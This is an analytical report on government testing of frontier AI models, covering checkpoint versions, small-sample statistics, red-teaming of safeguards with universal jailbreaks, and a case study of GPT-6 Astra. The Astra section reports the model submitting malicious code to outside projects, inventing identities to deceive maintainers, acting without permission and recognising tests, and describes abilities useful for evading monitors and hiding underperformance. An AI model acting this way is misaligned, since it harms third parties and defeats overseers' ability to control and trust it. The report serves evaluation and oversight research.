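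The mix-up affected the public debate. Some commentators had argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better at hacking than GPT-5.5, which was about right for the early checkpoint. Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests puts the released version about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (3 to 13 months at 90 per cent confidence), and GPT-5.5 only two to three months ahead. Readers of the April post had no way of knowing that there were two versions, because UK AISI called the model it tested simply Claude Mythos Preview.

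### Why the version matters for a framework

A developer has a duty to test the model it releases, because that is the model people can misuse. Outside testers, however, get whatever checkpoint the developer can provide while it is still working on the model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the defence think tank RUSI, write that evaluations before deployment typically use development checkpoints.

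Between that checkpoint and the release, the developer may train the model further, fix faults in its tool use, or add safeguards. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers wrote software to help it recover from errors, but they still thought a version better adapted to tools might score higher, and they made no claims about any other version. On one set of tasks with tools that might contain bugs, o1 succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts, compared with 73 per cent for the older o1-preview. The faults may explain part of that gap, and if they do, the score is weak evidence of how the released o1 would perform.

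The Claude report is less clear about which version the institutes tested. In the disclaimer, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that they had assessed a pre-deployment version and that an updated one might produce different findings. In the methods section, they called the model by the name Anthropic uses to sell the released version. Both statements can be true only if Anthropic changed nothing important before release, which the institutes did not claim.

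A worrying result is usually more likely than a reassuring one to hold for the released model, because further training tends to add abilities. UK AISI found in April that Mythos Preview could take over a weakly defended network but could not complete Cooling Tower. Only the first finding remained true of the newer checkpoint. Later training can also make a model less willing to help an attacker, so even a worrying result needs checking. In that case, though, the developer would have to show that the ability had become harder to elicit.

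This limits what government testing can show about the testing duty. To tell whether a government test applies to the released model, an outsider would need to know which version the institute tested, which version the developer released, and what the developer changed in between. Repeating some tests on the final version would also help. UK AISI did roughly this with Mythos Preview, but it published the second set of results about a month after Anthropic's partners received the model.

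### What ten runs can show

Six completed attacks out of ten look much better than three, but with so few runs the difference could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the odds. Suppose that the two checkpoints were equally good. Across both sets there were 20 runs and nine successes, and chance alone decided how many of the nine fell to each checkpoint. The probability that exactly k of them fell to the earlier one is

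C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine of the 20 runs succeed. In 62,120 of these, the split is at least as uneven as three against six. Two equally good checkpoints would therefore produce a gap this large about 37 per cent of the time.

Researchers usually treat a difference as established only if that figure, the p-value, is below 5 per cent. Since the earlier checkpoint completed 3 of its 10 runs, the newer one would have had to complete 9 of 10 to meet that threshold. If the true success rates were 30 and 60 per cent, UK AISI would need more than 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

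Even so, the newer checkpoint was probably better. It also completed Cooling Tower three times, while Epoch AI lists every other model at 0 of 10. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, a test that combines the two ranges gives a p-value of about 7 per cent, which is suggestive but short of the usual standard. Epoch AI's index, which draws on other hacking tests, also suggests that the newer checkpoint was better. The number of steps completed in each run would be more informative than a count of finished attacks, since a run that fails at step 31 gets much further than one that fails at step 5.

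The next table gives the range of true success rates consistent with various results. The first two rows show the usual two-sided 95 per cent interval, and the rows with no successes show the highest rate consistent with the data at 95 per cent confidence.

| Completed runs | Success rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 0 of 10 | up to 26% |
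| 0 of 100 | up to 3% |

The last two rows are based on the probability that a model fails n times in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if it succeeds with probability p on each run. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.26 for ten runs and 0.03 for a hundred. So a model that fails ten times in a row could still have a success rate of about one in four. An attacker who made ten attempts with such a model would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

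In November 2024, UK AISI reported that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed a fairly easy hacking task called "my first pwnie". In December, the same model, by then six months old, solved it in one of ten attempts, while o1 failed all ten. A model that solves a task 10 per cent of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 35 per cent of the time, so this result doesn't show that o1 was unable to solve the task.

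Small samples are therefore much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is not. If a framework defines a capability threshold by what a model *can* do, one properly checked success may be enough to show that the model has the ability. Testers need many more failures, on varied tasks, to support a claim that the model is below the threshold. Ten runs on The Last Ones test the model on only one network, and even a hundred would not show how it would do on another.

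### Effort and computing budget

Scores also depend on how hard the testers try, and in 2024 a few changes to the set-up already made a visible difference. US AISI had o1 answer 33 questions on molecular cloning 20 times each and took its most frequent answers, which raised its score to the level of human experts. On machine-learning tasks, o1 averaged 48 per cent, but 81 per cent when only the best of ten attempts at each task counted. Claude's results improved after UK AISI fixed two technical faults in its hacking set-up.

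More computing time, however, barely helped the upgraded Claude. US AISI allowed each model 100 messages per hacking challenge, and when it counted only the successes within the first 50, Claude's success rate dropped by less than one percentage point. On this test at least, the testers had little reason to expect that a higher message limit would change the result much.

By 2026, testers had switched to measuring the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its cyber ranges. It found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit and expected it to do better with more. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a UK AISI chart of progress against tokens, in which older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while the newest ones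 climb steeply past one million tokens.

UK AISI sets a far lower token limit when it tracks how the length of hacking tasks that models can complete grows over time. Each model gets at most 2.5 million tokens per task and only simple supporting software. UK AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do, but accepts it because the latest models succeed so often without the limit that it can no longer calculate the measure. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once UK AISI removed the limit.

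A low token budget makes sense for comparing models over several years, but it can mislead evaluators who are judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a determined attacker will not stop at 2.5 million tokens. Since OpenAI promises to test at a model's highest settings, a government score under a strict limit could fall below OpenAI's because of the limit alone, even if neither side made a mistake.

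Larger token budgets also make it harder to repeat runs. UK AISI ran several older models 15 times with up to 10 million tokens but only five times with up to 100 million, the most realistic budget. Ten runs at that budget can use up to a billion tokens. Telling two checkpoints apart would take 40 or more runs of each, or over four billion tokens per checkpoint.

Other features of the tests raise scores. UK AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but would not say whether it could break into well-defended ones. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity refers to reasonably well defended targets. Even if a model completed The Last Ones on every attempt, the result would not establish whether it met that threshold.

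### How much time testers get

In the public accounts of these tests, the institutes say very little about the testing window.

| Test | Version tested | What the institutes disclosed about the time |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | A pre-deployment version | A "limited period of access" before release; no number of days |
| o1, 2024 | An early version with faults in its use of tools | The same phrase; no number of days |
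| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | An early internal checkpoint, according to Epoch AI | Tested before deployment; no number of days |
| Mythos Preview, May 2026 | The version released to partners, according to Epoch AI | Received after the April post; no number of days |

Without a number, "limited" might mean five days or five weeks. The difference matters because UK AISI's most thorough tests can take several weeks. If readers knew that the testers had five days, they could rule out tests of that kind.

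Developers have several reasons to keep testing before release short. They earn nothing from a finished model until they release it, and a rival may release first. In 2024, some companies cited the risk of leaks as well as delay, and security is the more defensible argument. Hurel and colleagues say that giving outsiders access risks model theft, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after a test has ended, and they count time limits on access among established security principles. Google supported their project, which studied private testers rather than governments, but a government's login details can be stolen too. Developers can also argue that testing can continue after release, and in 2024 the institutes themselves planned longer tests of models already on the market.

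Testers reply that they need enough time to test rigorously, check their results and report back before deployment, while the developer can still act on the findings. To accommodate developers, the AI Security Institute designs its tests and drafts its reports before it receives a model, so it can start testing immediately. It also gives each company and test a code name and restricts information to the staff who need it. These measures address the worry about leaks fairly well, but they don't shorten the time a model needs to work through a long attack or an expert needs to find out why it failed.

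Users have no such deadline. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, about the earlier version of that model, argued that testers with shallow access could easily miss dangerous abilities that users would eventually find, given much more time and techniques not yet invented. This is a good argument for testing both before and after release. It also weakens the developers' suggestion that later tests can replace earlier ones, because users may already have found a dangerous ability by the time later tests reveal it.

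UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", a model available earlier and similar enough to the one the developer will release. This would give testers more time, but they would be less sure that the results apply to the released model. The institute acknowledges that nobody has settled how similar the proxy must be. A sensible arrangement might combine long tests of an early checkpoint with a short repeat on the final version. But ten runs would catch only very large changes. A rise from three completed attacks to six, as with Mythos Preview, could still be due to chance.

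## ChatGPT agent and Claude: how far testers could see into the safeguards

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of how CAISI and UK AISI had attacked their safeguards over the preceding months. The testers tried to get past the models' protections with the companies' help, whereas the hacking tests of o1 and Mythos Preview measured what those models could do. The safeguard tests remain the best documented cases of government testers getting deep access.

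### What the companies handed over

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) covers two pieces of work. From May 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. OpenAI was preparing these safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code on a user's behalf. CAISI looked mainly at whether an outsider could turn ChatGPT agent against the person using it.

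OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes several layers of biological safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a monitor, a second AI model that determines whether the user sees the answer. Software and human reviewers also look for accounts to ban. When a request gets no answer, neither users nor testers with ordinary access can easily tell which layer was responsible.

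UK AISI could tell, because OpenAI gave it:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public;
- "helpful-only" versions of the models, with some of the guardrails removed;
- the internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse;
- the monitor's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it decides;
- tests with some protections switched off, including the system that bans accounts.

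Anthropic gave testers similar access, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They had models with protection ranging from none to full, and could see the scores the classifiers gave each exchange. Anthropic also shared its "safeguards reports" and documents on the safeguards' design, known weaknesses and detailed content rules.

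In repeated rounds, UK AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI strengthened it, with meetings about once a week. Anthropic kept daily channels open during critical phases. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. NIST described CAISI's part in equally general terms. Both institutes referred readers to the companies' posts for the rest, so nearly all the figures come from the companies under test.

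### Weaknesses and repairs

| Test | Weaknesses | Repair | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent | Seven universal jailbreaks in four rounds | OpenAI patched all seven | Before the launch on 17 July 2025; testers had yet to try the updated system |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, May to August | More than a dozen detailed reports from UK AISI | Changes to the product, to enforcement and to the classifiers | Continued through the launches of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 |
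| Security of ChatGPT agent | Two vulnerabilities found by CAISI | Within one business day of the report | Apparently after the launch |
| Claude's classifiers | Five kinds of weakness, no total | Patches and one redesign; work on a recent finding continued | Before and after deployment |

The seven jailbreaks may be among the dozen or more reports, so adding the two figures could count them twice. AISI later put the total from its biosecurity work with both companies at "dozens of vulnerabilities".

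A universal jailbreak works on a whole range of forbidden requests, which makes it much more serious than a single bad answer. One of those found at Anthropic exposed a weakness so general that the company redesigned its safeguards instead of patching them. The two vulnerabilities CAISI found could, under certain conditions, have let an attacker take control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. Its team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker and realized otherwise only after further analysis, so with a shorter test it might well have wrongly dismissed them.

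OpenAI held ChatGPT agent back until it had patched the seven jailbreaks, but didn't wait for the testers to confirm that the patches worked. On launch day, it wrote that it "will share our updated system with them for further testing". CAISI used its early access to learn how the system was built and attacked the released version later, so the public was probably already using the product when CAISI found the two vulnerabilities. OpenAI fixed them quickly, within one business day of CAISI's report, but doesn't say how long they had been open. Anthropic gives no dates for its repairs.

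AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an independent commentary, objected that red-teamers had found vulnerabilities and OpenAI had fixed them, "so now it's unclear how hard it is to find vulnerabilities". This is a good objection, because seven repaired jailbreaks could mean that few are left, or that testers find a new one whenever they look. Knowing how many jailbreaks testers found in each of the four rounds, and how many hours they spent, would have helped readers judge which is true. OpenAI partly answers the objection in its September post, which says that by the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got a real attacker banned.

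The system card has figures for the separate layers, but they cannot settle the matter either. On difficult prompts written by testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the model by itself gave a safe response 87.9 per cent of the time. The classifier recognised 96.0 per cent of biology content, and the monitor caught 83.8 per cent of the dangerous content in a set of hard examples. If these rates applied to the same requests and the layers failed independently, the share of dangerous requests that got through would be

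(1 − 0.879) × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024,

or about one in 42. Neither condition holds. OpenAI measured each layer on different material, and a universal jailbreak is dangerous because it makes the layers fail together. Testers find such failures by attacking the whole system. OpenAI called this part of UK AISI's work "especially beneficial", since it exposed faults in the product's configuration that let harmful content through without triggering moderation at all.

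### A scale of access depth

In their RUSI paper, Hurel and colleagues use a three-level scale that Jacob Charnock and other researchers proposed in January 2026. They also rate the security risks of each kind of access. The table places the 2025 tests on the scale.

| Level | What testers get | What the institutes got in 2025 | Risks rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers and refusals, with basic documents | Use of ChatGPT agent before and after its launch | Testers or intruders get past the safeguards |
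| Grey-box | Some of the model's workings, such as raw reasoning; test results; the ability to train the model further | Helpful-only versions, the monitor's reasoning, classifier scores, protections switched off | Test results leak by accident |
| White-box | Weights, architecture, training data, design documents and internal findings | Designs of safeguards and, from Anthropic, safeguards reports; neither company mentions weights | Someone steals the model or tampers with it |

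On the whole, the tests were grey-box, with some documents from the white-box level. This classification is approximate because the scale describes access to a model, and much of what the institutes saw belonged to the safeguards around it. The institutes could watch the safeguards work and read how the companies had designed them. Nothing in the companies' posts suggests that the institutes could inspect the models' weights or training data.

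Deeper access generally carries more security risk, but even black-box access carries some, since someone can train an imitation of a model on its answers. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access, because it can let an intruder remove protections or plant hidden behaviour that affects every later user. They rate the risk of theft from read access to the internals as high, though they call their ratings indicative.

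For the 2025 tests, theft of the model was probably a smaller worry than a leak of the findings. A file containing working jailbreaks and the design of the safeguards would be very useful to an attacker, at least until the company fixed the weaknesses. Hurel and colleagues recommend need-to-know approval, isolated working environments, login details that expire automatically and agreed rules for disclosing weaknesses, all of which are compatible with deep access. The institutes also have security work to do. On 1 October 2026, AISI published an update on recent security changes to its evaluations and "the work that remains".

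Nobody has settled how much access is enough. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but according to Hurel and colleagues, the code does not define what appropriate access means in practice. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves how much access to give, and judging by the results, they were fairly generous.

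### Working safeguards and sufficient safeguards

These tests are the closest an institute's testing comes to checking whether a developer has met a duty in its own framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the product as "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Its Preparedness Framework then required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and UK AISI attacked those safeguards while OpenAI was still building them. A jailbreak that works every time is direct evidence that a promised protection has failed, whereas a score on a hacking or biology test bears on a framework only after the developer has decided whether the model crosses a threshold.

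CAISI's two vulnerabilities are less relevant here, although users might find them more alarming. The framework covers only catastrophic harm, and a hijacked browsing session is much less severe.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, not the testers, judged the safeguards sufficient, using an internal report that the system card only summarizes. OpenAI accepted that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after the launch. It considered the risk sufficiently minimized because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, users who looked for them might be banned, and it expected to notice and fix any that became public. By its own analysis, an attacker would need to keep probing for weeks or months to cause severe harm. On this reasoning, the seven jailbreaks do not breach the framework, and finding more would not either, so long as OpenAI fixes them and believes the next one will be hard to find.

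This standard is defensible, because no developer could release a highly capable model if a framework demanded safeguards that nobody could ever get past. Deep access also makes safeguards look weaker than they are in ordinary use. OpenAI points out that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for a criminal to discover, since UK AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and did not have to worry about bans. Whether the safeguards are sufficient depends on how much harder, and in this case OpenAI made that estimate about its own product.

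OpenAI reports that, in UK AISI's view, the safeguards were "substantially strengthened" over the course of the work. The comparison is with the safeguards of May 2025, and safeguards can improve a great deal and still fall short of a standard. Neither company's account mentions an institute's opinion on whether the company's standard had been met.

OpenAI also determined much of what the institutes tested. In the tests described in the system card, it supplied them with specific queries, and its policies defined biological misuse. The results show how well the safeguards blocked what OpenAI wanted to block, but they are weaker evidence of whether OpenAI chose the right things to block. The company admits that experts sometimes disagree with its boundaries, though it believes it errs on the side of caution.

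Anthropic's promise about its filters would be easier to check, because it sets the first version of the Constitutional Classifiers as a minimum. An institute that has attacked several versions could compare how long each takes to break and say whether the promise holds. Anthropic also gave the testers its safeguards reports, a step OpenAI's account does not mention. It says the institutes questioned its assumptions and identified where its threat models (its accounts of how people might misuse a model) might need more evidence. The testers were therefore examining the company's argument as well as its filters. UK AISI had some preparation, having published an example of such an argument for misuse safeguards in May 2025. But neither institute published an assessment of Anthropic's case, so outsiders learn only that Anthropic found the comments "invaluable".

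### UK AISI's later findings

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results from two years of testing. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. With these jailbreaks, it could get forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The effort needed to get past safeguards had risen sharply in some cases. UK AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes for one and more than seven hours for the other, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. It also warns that a system's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate real risk, since the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

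Progress elsewhere was uneven, and some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. Systems were often much better protected against biological misuse than against other kinds. Protection also varied within a single category of misuse, with some systems answering certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably safer, and general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness among models in a public attack competition (R² = 0.097). UK AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

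That conclusion ought to matter for the safeguards duty, because it means a developer with weak protections could probably have had better ones. But readers cannot apply it to a particular developer, because AISI does not name the two systems in its main comparison and says the report is not meant to compare particular models or companies. Withholding the names may help the institute keep its voluntary access, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing the ten-minute result with the framework of the company concerned.

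The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that OpenAI provided the requests. The six hours cannot be compared directly with the seven hours in the earlier test, which concerned biology. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from verifying how well the final version worked. As with ChatGPT agent the year before, OpenAI released the product without the testers having confirmed that the repaired safeguards worked.

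Testers outside government have since published comparisons that do name companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a research organisation that had also tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, while its attacks broke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The strong results for Claude and GPT don't contradict UK AISI's record of finding a way past every system, since the models are newer and FAR.AI's estimate doesn't rule out a jailbreak by a better-funded attacker. In February 2026, AISI had introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best defended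 systems.

In July 2026, AISI published early lessons from attacking frontier AI companies' internal monitors. The public cannot try out such monitors, so testers depend on the developers' cooperation even more than they did with ChatGPT agent and Claude.

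## GPT-6 Astra: government test results and the developer's threshold decision

A safety framework's stronger protections depend on the developer deciding that a model has reached a capability threshold. In August and September 2026, OpenAI made such a decision about GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, and UK AISI tested the same model before its release. Both published results. Their tests mostly measured different things, and the results of their most similar tests supported opposite conclusions.

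### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI first concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, attributes this conclusion to a few days of internal evaluations and the views of experts. The company tightened security around Astra, paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements, and promised to "work with relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" to test what the model could do.

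On 18 August OpenAI said it had "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September it announced that Astra did, and in the same post judged the safeguards good enough for release. The release began two days later. A limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defence got the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It warned that the new safeguards might also interrupt harmless work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

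The timing of the designation matters because OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on the day it declared the safeguards sufficient, so the model was never officially Critical while its safeguards were officially inadequate. This doesn't look like an evasion, because OpenAI had already spent 25 days delaying parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its controls, on the grounds that the model might be Critical. But a company that chooses the date of a threshold decision also chooses when the resulting duties begin, and an outside test of the model cannot show whether it chose the right date.

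### The evidence for the decision

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to build working exploits of every severity for unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many hardened critical systems, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's experts tested this. They had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system kernel, with access to the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to contribute ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections and asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took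 another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

OpenAI also ran automated tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public set of known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra's best success rate on this version was 31.5 per cent. Another new test used 22 targets, mostly programs that read files, modelled on software in OpenAI's internal systems. Astra exploited flaws in 10 of them, compared with one for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

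The only outside tester that OpenAI credits in its account of the cyber threshold is Irregular, a private security company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the company's main test, which uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-day attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

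A sceptic could have used this evidence to argue that Astra was still below Critical. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and Astra did not breach the fully hardened targets in the only outside test. OpenAI chose the stricter reading of its own threshold, even though this brought delays and safeguards that interrupt paying customers. A less careful company could have kept Astra at High under the same wording, and Irregular's figures alone could not have proved that company wrong.

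### UK AISI's test of unrequested attacks

UK AISI's findings on Astra appear in the parts of the system card about alignment (whether the model does what its users and developers intend) and about how well people can monitor the model, but not among the evidence for the cyber threshold.

The institute built a new test to see whether Astra would attack targets on the internet that were not part of its assigned exercise. The test focused on supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be switched on by accident. Other AI models generated the response to every command, so Astra could not reach a real network or software project. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off.

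UK AISI had good reason to simulate everything. In an earlier evaluation, it had given agents live internet access so they could download tools. OpenAI later wrote that two of the 19 events identified in that evaluation involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the agents had permission to attack only the simulated networks.

When the instructions for the new test did not mention whether Astra could use the internet, it carried out the unwanted behaviour in 60 of 499 runs. It wrote malicious code and submitted it to an open-source project outside the exercise. It invented identities to deceive the project's developers, and made useful contributions first to gain their trust. When UK AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs.

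In a subset of runs that were more likely to go wrong, Astra considered the limits of its task in its reasoning every time and still often exceeded them. It often tried to get the user's permission (81 per cent), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 per cent), in some cases after recognising that they were automated.

AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release began, and reported that Astra engaged in such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2 per cent for Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

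The September figure is more than twice the 12 per cent in the system card. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the system card's result, 60 of 499 runs, is compatible only with true rates of about 9 to 15 per cent. UK AISI probably used a different mix of scenarios or counted attacks differently, so the gap does not show that the model changed.

### Opposite results on staying within limits

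OpenAI said on release day that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's own tests strongly support this, but UK AISI's comparison contradicts it.

| Behaviour tested | Tester | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a planted target outside the assigned hacking task | OpenAI | 0% | 55.4% |
| Attempts to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 0% | 5% |
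| Looking for another way after a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 19% | 64% |
| Supply-chain attacks, internet access not mentioned | UK AISI, in the system card | 12% | No figure in the card |
| Supply-chain attacks, internet access more explicitly ruled out | UK AISI, in the system card | 0.4% | No figure in the card |
| Unrequested supply-chain attacks, published 28 September | UK AISI | 29.2% | 6.3% |

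The system card gave UK AISI's rates for Astra but not the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test. Anyone deciding in early September whether to trust Astra with a long task could see that it sometimes attacked outsiders in simulation, but not that its predecessor did so less often.

Part of the conflict may come from how clearly the testers stated the limits. A more explicit ban cut Astra's rate by a factor of about 30, which fits OpenAI's finding that Astra follows stated restrictions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI designed the planted-target test to measure whether a model respects unstated limits, and Astra made no attempts in that test. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have scored lower on UK AISI's test because it is worse at the patient deception such an attack requires.

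Astra's suspicion that it is being tested makes all of these results harder to interpret. In UK AISI's test, it often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has worked out that nobody can be hurt, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. UK AISI acknowledged this and was running further experiments when OpenAI published the card. But a model that misbehaves only when it believes it is in a simulation is still unsafe if it can be wrong about that. UK AISI pointed out that, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

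The same suspicion could make OpenAI's results look too good, since a model that recognises a planted target may leave it alone. Apollo Research, a private organisation that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found that at one of the higher reasoning settings the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples. Given this awareness and a testing period of only three days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. OpenAI warned that a zero in the planted-target test does not show that Astra would respect every limit in practice.

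### UK AISI's findings on monitoring

OpenAI relies partly on a second AI system that reads Astra's written reasoning and actions and can stop a task. UK AISI measured abilities that might help a model get past this kind of monitoring. A monitor has less evidence to work with when a model needs to write less down and can control what it writes. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra had a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. When told to make its written reasoning follow a constraint, Astra complied in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

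OpenAI's own tests also found that Astra had become harder to monitor and could hide deliberate underperformance on tests when told to. UK AISI did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor, and it made no claim about how monitorable the model was overall. It could not complete the tests in which Astra works as an agent, and it cited limited testing time as one reason its analysis lacked depth. It also warned that Astra might have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate the time horizon.

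OpenAI gives ordinary users summaries of the model's reasoning rather than the reasoning itself. UK AISI also found that up to 80 per cent of these summaries were missing in long simulated hacking tasks. OpenAI's own monitor uses the full reasoning, so the missing summaries mainly affect outsiders who want to supervise the model themselves, including UK AISI, which intended to use the summaries in its cyber evaluations.

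### What OpenAI did with the findings

UK AISI's results were in the system card on 3 September, so the institute must have given them to OpenAI by then, but OpenAI does not say when. Its announcement of 1 September mentions no government institute, and the published documents do not show whether UK AISI reported before or after OpenAI judged Astra Critical and the safeguards sufficient.

OpenAI does describe how it made the decision about the safeguards. An internal Safeguards Report, summarized in the card, informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and then the leadership's determination. OpenAI does not say whether the report included UK AISI's findings, or whether those findings led the company to change a safeguard or delay anything, though they may have. In its accounts of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 the year before, OpenAI had credited the institute with specific improvements.

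The findings could hardly have decided whether Astra met the Critical threshold, which depends on what the model can do to real, hardened systems. UK AISI measured what Astra is inclined to do in a setting where another AI model determines whether an attack works. Even a rate of 100 per cent would not have shown that the malicious code would fool an actual maintainer.

The government test results were more relevant to OpenAI's safeguards than to its threshold decision. OpenAI says a model like Astra could cause severe cyber harm either at the direction of a malicious user or by taking unauthorised action on its own. The safeguards have to cover both, and the supply-chain test bears directly on the second. However, the test covered only the model, without the cyber classifiers. In the released product, OpenAI's monitor can pause or end a conversation when it detects serious misbehaviour. The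 monitor runs while the agent works, and OpenAI admits that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor but was confident in releasing it because, in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. This argument would have been weaker if OpenAI had presented UK AISI's comparison alongside it. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the institute's unflattering findings on the first day, but it did not explain how it weighed them against its own results.

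The US government may also have tested Astra. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) lists the government among the model's first testers, but OpenAI's card does not confirm this. The card's sections on outside testing name UK AISI and several private organisations but not CAISI, though CAISI could have tested the model without OpenAI mentioning it.

### Government results in the frameworks

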